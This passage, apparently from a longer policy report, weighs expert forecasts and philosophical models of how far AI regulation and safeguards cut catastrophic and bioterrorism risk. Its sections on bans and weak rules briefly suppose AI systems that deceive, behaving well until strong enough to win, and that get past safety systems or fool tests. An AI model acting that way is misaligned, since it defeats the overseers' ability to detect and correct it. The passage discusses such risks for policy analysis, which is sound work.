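| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The influenza scenario, with safeguards | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, the safeguards lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a 68% reduction. AI had added 0.95 percentage points to the baseline risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 of them, or 89% of the increase. The study's abstract mentions only the 1.5% and the 0.4%, which come from different scenarios, so comparing them overstates the reductions as 73% and 92%. Even the 68% and 89% are approximate, because they are based on group medians, not each expert's own before-and-after estimates.

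The result is also not the effect of AI regulation alone. The package had three parts:

- Frontier models would have to be proprietary, so that nobody could download their weights.
- AI companies would add protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
- Major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders.

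Order screening works no matter which model an attacker has used, including a stolen one, so it may account for much of the reduction. None of the four AI laws described earlier requires frontier models to be proprietary anywhere, including China, where many of the best open-weight models come from.

Even with all three safeguards, AI would add about 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk. That is 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the one-in-a-million threshold.

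*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports similar results from a separate model. It estimates that AI assistance could raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, and that safeguards could reduce this significantly.

### How good are the forecasters?

Some of the forecasts behind these numbers have since proved wrong, in both directions. Most of the forecasters thought AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

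They then overestimated how much AI would help in a real laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit, randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet alone or the internet and the language models of summer 2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. The novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the outcome. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with language models to succeed, and 12% of those without. In fact, 5.2% of those with language models and 6.6% of those without succeeded, and the difference was not statistically significant.

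The virologists made the least accurate predictions, with medians of 40% and 30%, so knowing the subject did not make people good at forecasting it. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with medians of 16% and 8%.

After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. The small change is reasonable because the trial measured one step an attacker would have to complete. It could not show how many people want to cause an epidemic, whether they could get the materials, or whether the disease would spread. Newer models may also help attackers more. The forecasters said they would put the risk at 0.7% if a later trial found a 25% success rate with language models and 5% without.

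### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range of dangers, with 24 kinds of AI risk from discrimination to weapons. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur within five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

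The experts made their estimates for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments "continue their existing practices but do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". Under "pragmatic mitigations", they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The table shows the average chance of a catastrophe in each scenario for five of the risks. The last column is calculated from rounded figures.

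| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| AI systems pursuing the wrong goals | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The experts expected mitigation to reduce the severity of all 24 risks, but still gave each at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. A 12% chance over five years is about 2.5% a year if the risk is constant, or 25,000 times the one-in-a-million level.

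These figures don't isolate the effect of regulation, because business as usual already includes existing laws and companies' own safety work, and the mitigations include voluntary efforts. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the descriptions short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. California adopted SB 53 while the survey was under way, so one expert might have counted it as an existing practice and another as a new mitigation. The researchers also didn't ask the experts which measures would work.

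The absolute numbers are probably less reliable than the direction of change. A loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe, which is less than the damage Hurricane Katrina did in 2005. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but those tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly, as around 800 million deaths. The 24 probabilities also can't be added together, because one disaster could involve several of the risks.

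### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, take a different approach. They are philosophers, and instead of surveying people they ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive AI over the next few thousand years. By "survive" they mean avoiding extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They describe four main ways this could happen:

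1. **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans research that would make it extremely powerful.
3. **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
4. **Oversight.** Powerful AI with dangerous goals exists, but people can reliably detect and disable it.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If t, c, a and o are the chances that each succeeds, given that the ones before it have failed, then:

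chance of destruction = (1 − t) × (1 − c) × (1 − a) × (1 − o)

Cappelen and colleagues work this out for several imaginary people with different views.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
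| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They think the difficulties facing each route make the strong optimist's numbers unreasonable, and that the chance of destruction is at least about 5%.

In this scheme, a ban is the second route, and ordinary regulation has no row of its own but mostly supports the fourth. Cappelen and colleagues list ordinary regulation among the fourth route's "fallible bottlenecks", safeguards that each let some danger through. They argue that small risks accumulate over thousands of years, and that as AI improves, its new abilities will at times outpace the methods for controlling it.

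The formula can still show what a good rule might achieve. If regulation raised the moderate optimist's figure for oversight from 50% to 90%, the chance of destruction would fall from 6.25% to 1.25%, an 80% reduction. A risk averaging one in a million a year adds up to about 0.3% over 3,000 years. To bring the chance of destruction down to that level with the other three routes unchanged, oversight would have to succeed 97.6% of the time.

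The result depends on the percentages in the table, which are assumptions, and on how many routes one counts. A fifth route with a 50% chance of success would halve the moderate optimist's figure to about 3%. Each estimate also has to assume that the earlier routes have failed, and ignoring this would make the figure too low. Someone who gives oversight a 50% chance in general should probably give it less in a world where powerful AI is already hostile.

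### The case against relying on a ban

A worldwide ban would be the strongest form of regulation, and Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to it. People disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's survival. Governments and companies expect large benefits from more powerful systems. Even those that think AI is too risky may fail to coordinate on stopping, because they are racing each other.

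A ban would also have to last. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that a rule allowing current systems but forbidding stronger ones could last, because the line between them is unclear. They cite the decline of airships after the Hindenburg disaster and of nuclear construction after Three Mile Island as partial precedents, but add that no such decline has lasted a thousand years. The nuclear example has already weakened, since two new reactors started operating at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024.

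They think a serious accident is one of the more likely ways a ban could happen. The accident would have to be large enough to alarm people without killing everyone. AI would have to be clearly responsible, and engineers would have to be unable to blame a fault that they could easily fix. Preventing such an accident may therefore remove the best chance of preventing a worse one. For example, suppose a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody bans anything, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity.

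Cappelen and colleagues want safety advocates to be ready to use accidents to win support for a ban. They add that anyone who takes this seriously has a reason to prefer liability after an accident over licensing before release, because licensing prevents more of the accidents that might lead to a ban. They do not conclude, however, that people should let every accident happen.

Replying in *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come or might not be necessary. They also doubt that the strategy would work, because companies could present a small accident as a technical fault, a very large one might come too late, and a deceptive AI might give no warning, behaving well until it was strong enough to win.

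Sterri and Skjelbred's alternative is to use anger about lost jobs. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries, unions and small businesses might demand an international ban on frontier research, which would incidentally protect humanity. They argue that job losses are harder than an accident to dismiss as a technical fault. But gradual losses might not unite workers, so the strategy could mean allowing faster automation, or even encouraging it. They admit that this is ethically dubious and could backfire, since mass unemployment might bring authoritarian governments to power or leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI.

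Timing is also a problem, because AI might become dangerous in a laboratory before it has replaced many workers. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that developers need profitable products to keep their investors, so widespread automation should come first. That is plausible for companies that sell their best models, but less so for one that keeps its best model for internal research. Neither paper estimates how likely a ban is to succeed.

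### Weak rules as preparation for stronger ones

People who want a ban can still support much weaker rules, such as disclosure laws and compulsory tests. These rules probably do little directly to prevent loss of control, since companies write their own safety frameworks and a dangerous model could probably fool a test. The indirect effects may be larger. Governments have to know who can carry out dangerous training before they can restrict it. Incident reports and whistleblower protections also make the public more likely to hear about any early failure.

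It is less clear that passing a weak law makes a strong one more likely. Psychologists have studied a similar effect in individuals, the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a large one. Beaman and colleagues combined the experiments in 1983 and found mixed results, with some experiments showing the opposite effect. After passing a weak law, legislators may instead decide that they have dealt with AI and move on to other issues.

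The American laws so far give some support to both views, since Illinois went further than California but New York weakened its law before it took effect. There are too few cases to tell whether California's law led to the stronger one in Illinois or whether growing public concern caused both.

Weak rules could also take up time that campaigners might have spent on stronger ones. Campaigners lose little time this way when no stronger bill is available, because an organisation can endorse a modest law in an afternoon.

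### Why no experiment can measure the effect

An experiment on regulation would need many similar worlds, some with a law and some without. Suppose a law halved the annual chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. Statisticians would need about 4,700 years of observation with the law and another 4,700 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Countries cannot serve as the separate worlds, because a catastrophe that began in one could kill people in all of them.

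Researchers can run experiments on the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Active Site tested whether language models help novices in a laboratory, and others could test whether a rule makes jailbreaks harder or gets companies to report more incidents. These experiments are worthwhile, but someone still has to judge how much each step affects the risk of catastrophe. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought that a fivefold increase in novices' success would roughly double the risk of an outbreak, but no trial could check that estimate.

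Surveys that assume a policy is in force also leave out the chance that it is never adopted. If the biological safeguards had a 30% chance of adoption, the expected risk in the influenza scenario would be about 1%, not 0.4%, because there would be a 70% chance of the risk staying at 1.25%. The doubts of RAND's experts therefore also apply to the more encouraging forecasts.

The two surveys that estimated the effect of mitigation used different methods, but the experts in both expected it to reduce the risk a great deal and still leave a substantial risk. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the experts come from a small field and may have read the same arguments. Elie Alhajjar also co-wrote both the RAND report and the Delphi study.

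The experts disagree much more about how large the risk is to begin with. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the forecasters put the annual chance of a large human-caused outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. Safeguards would have to remove 98% of the risk to reduce it from 0.005% to one in a million, and 99.99% to reduce it from 1%. In the median expert's forecasts, the biological safeguards removed 68% of the risk. The mitigations in the Delphi study removed between 39% and 58% of each of the five risks in the table.
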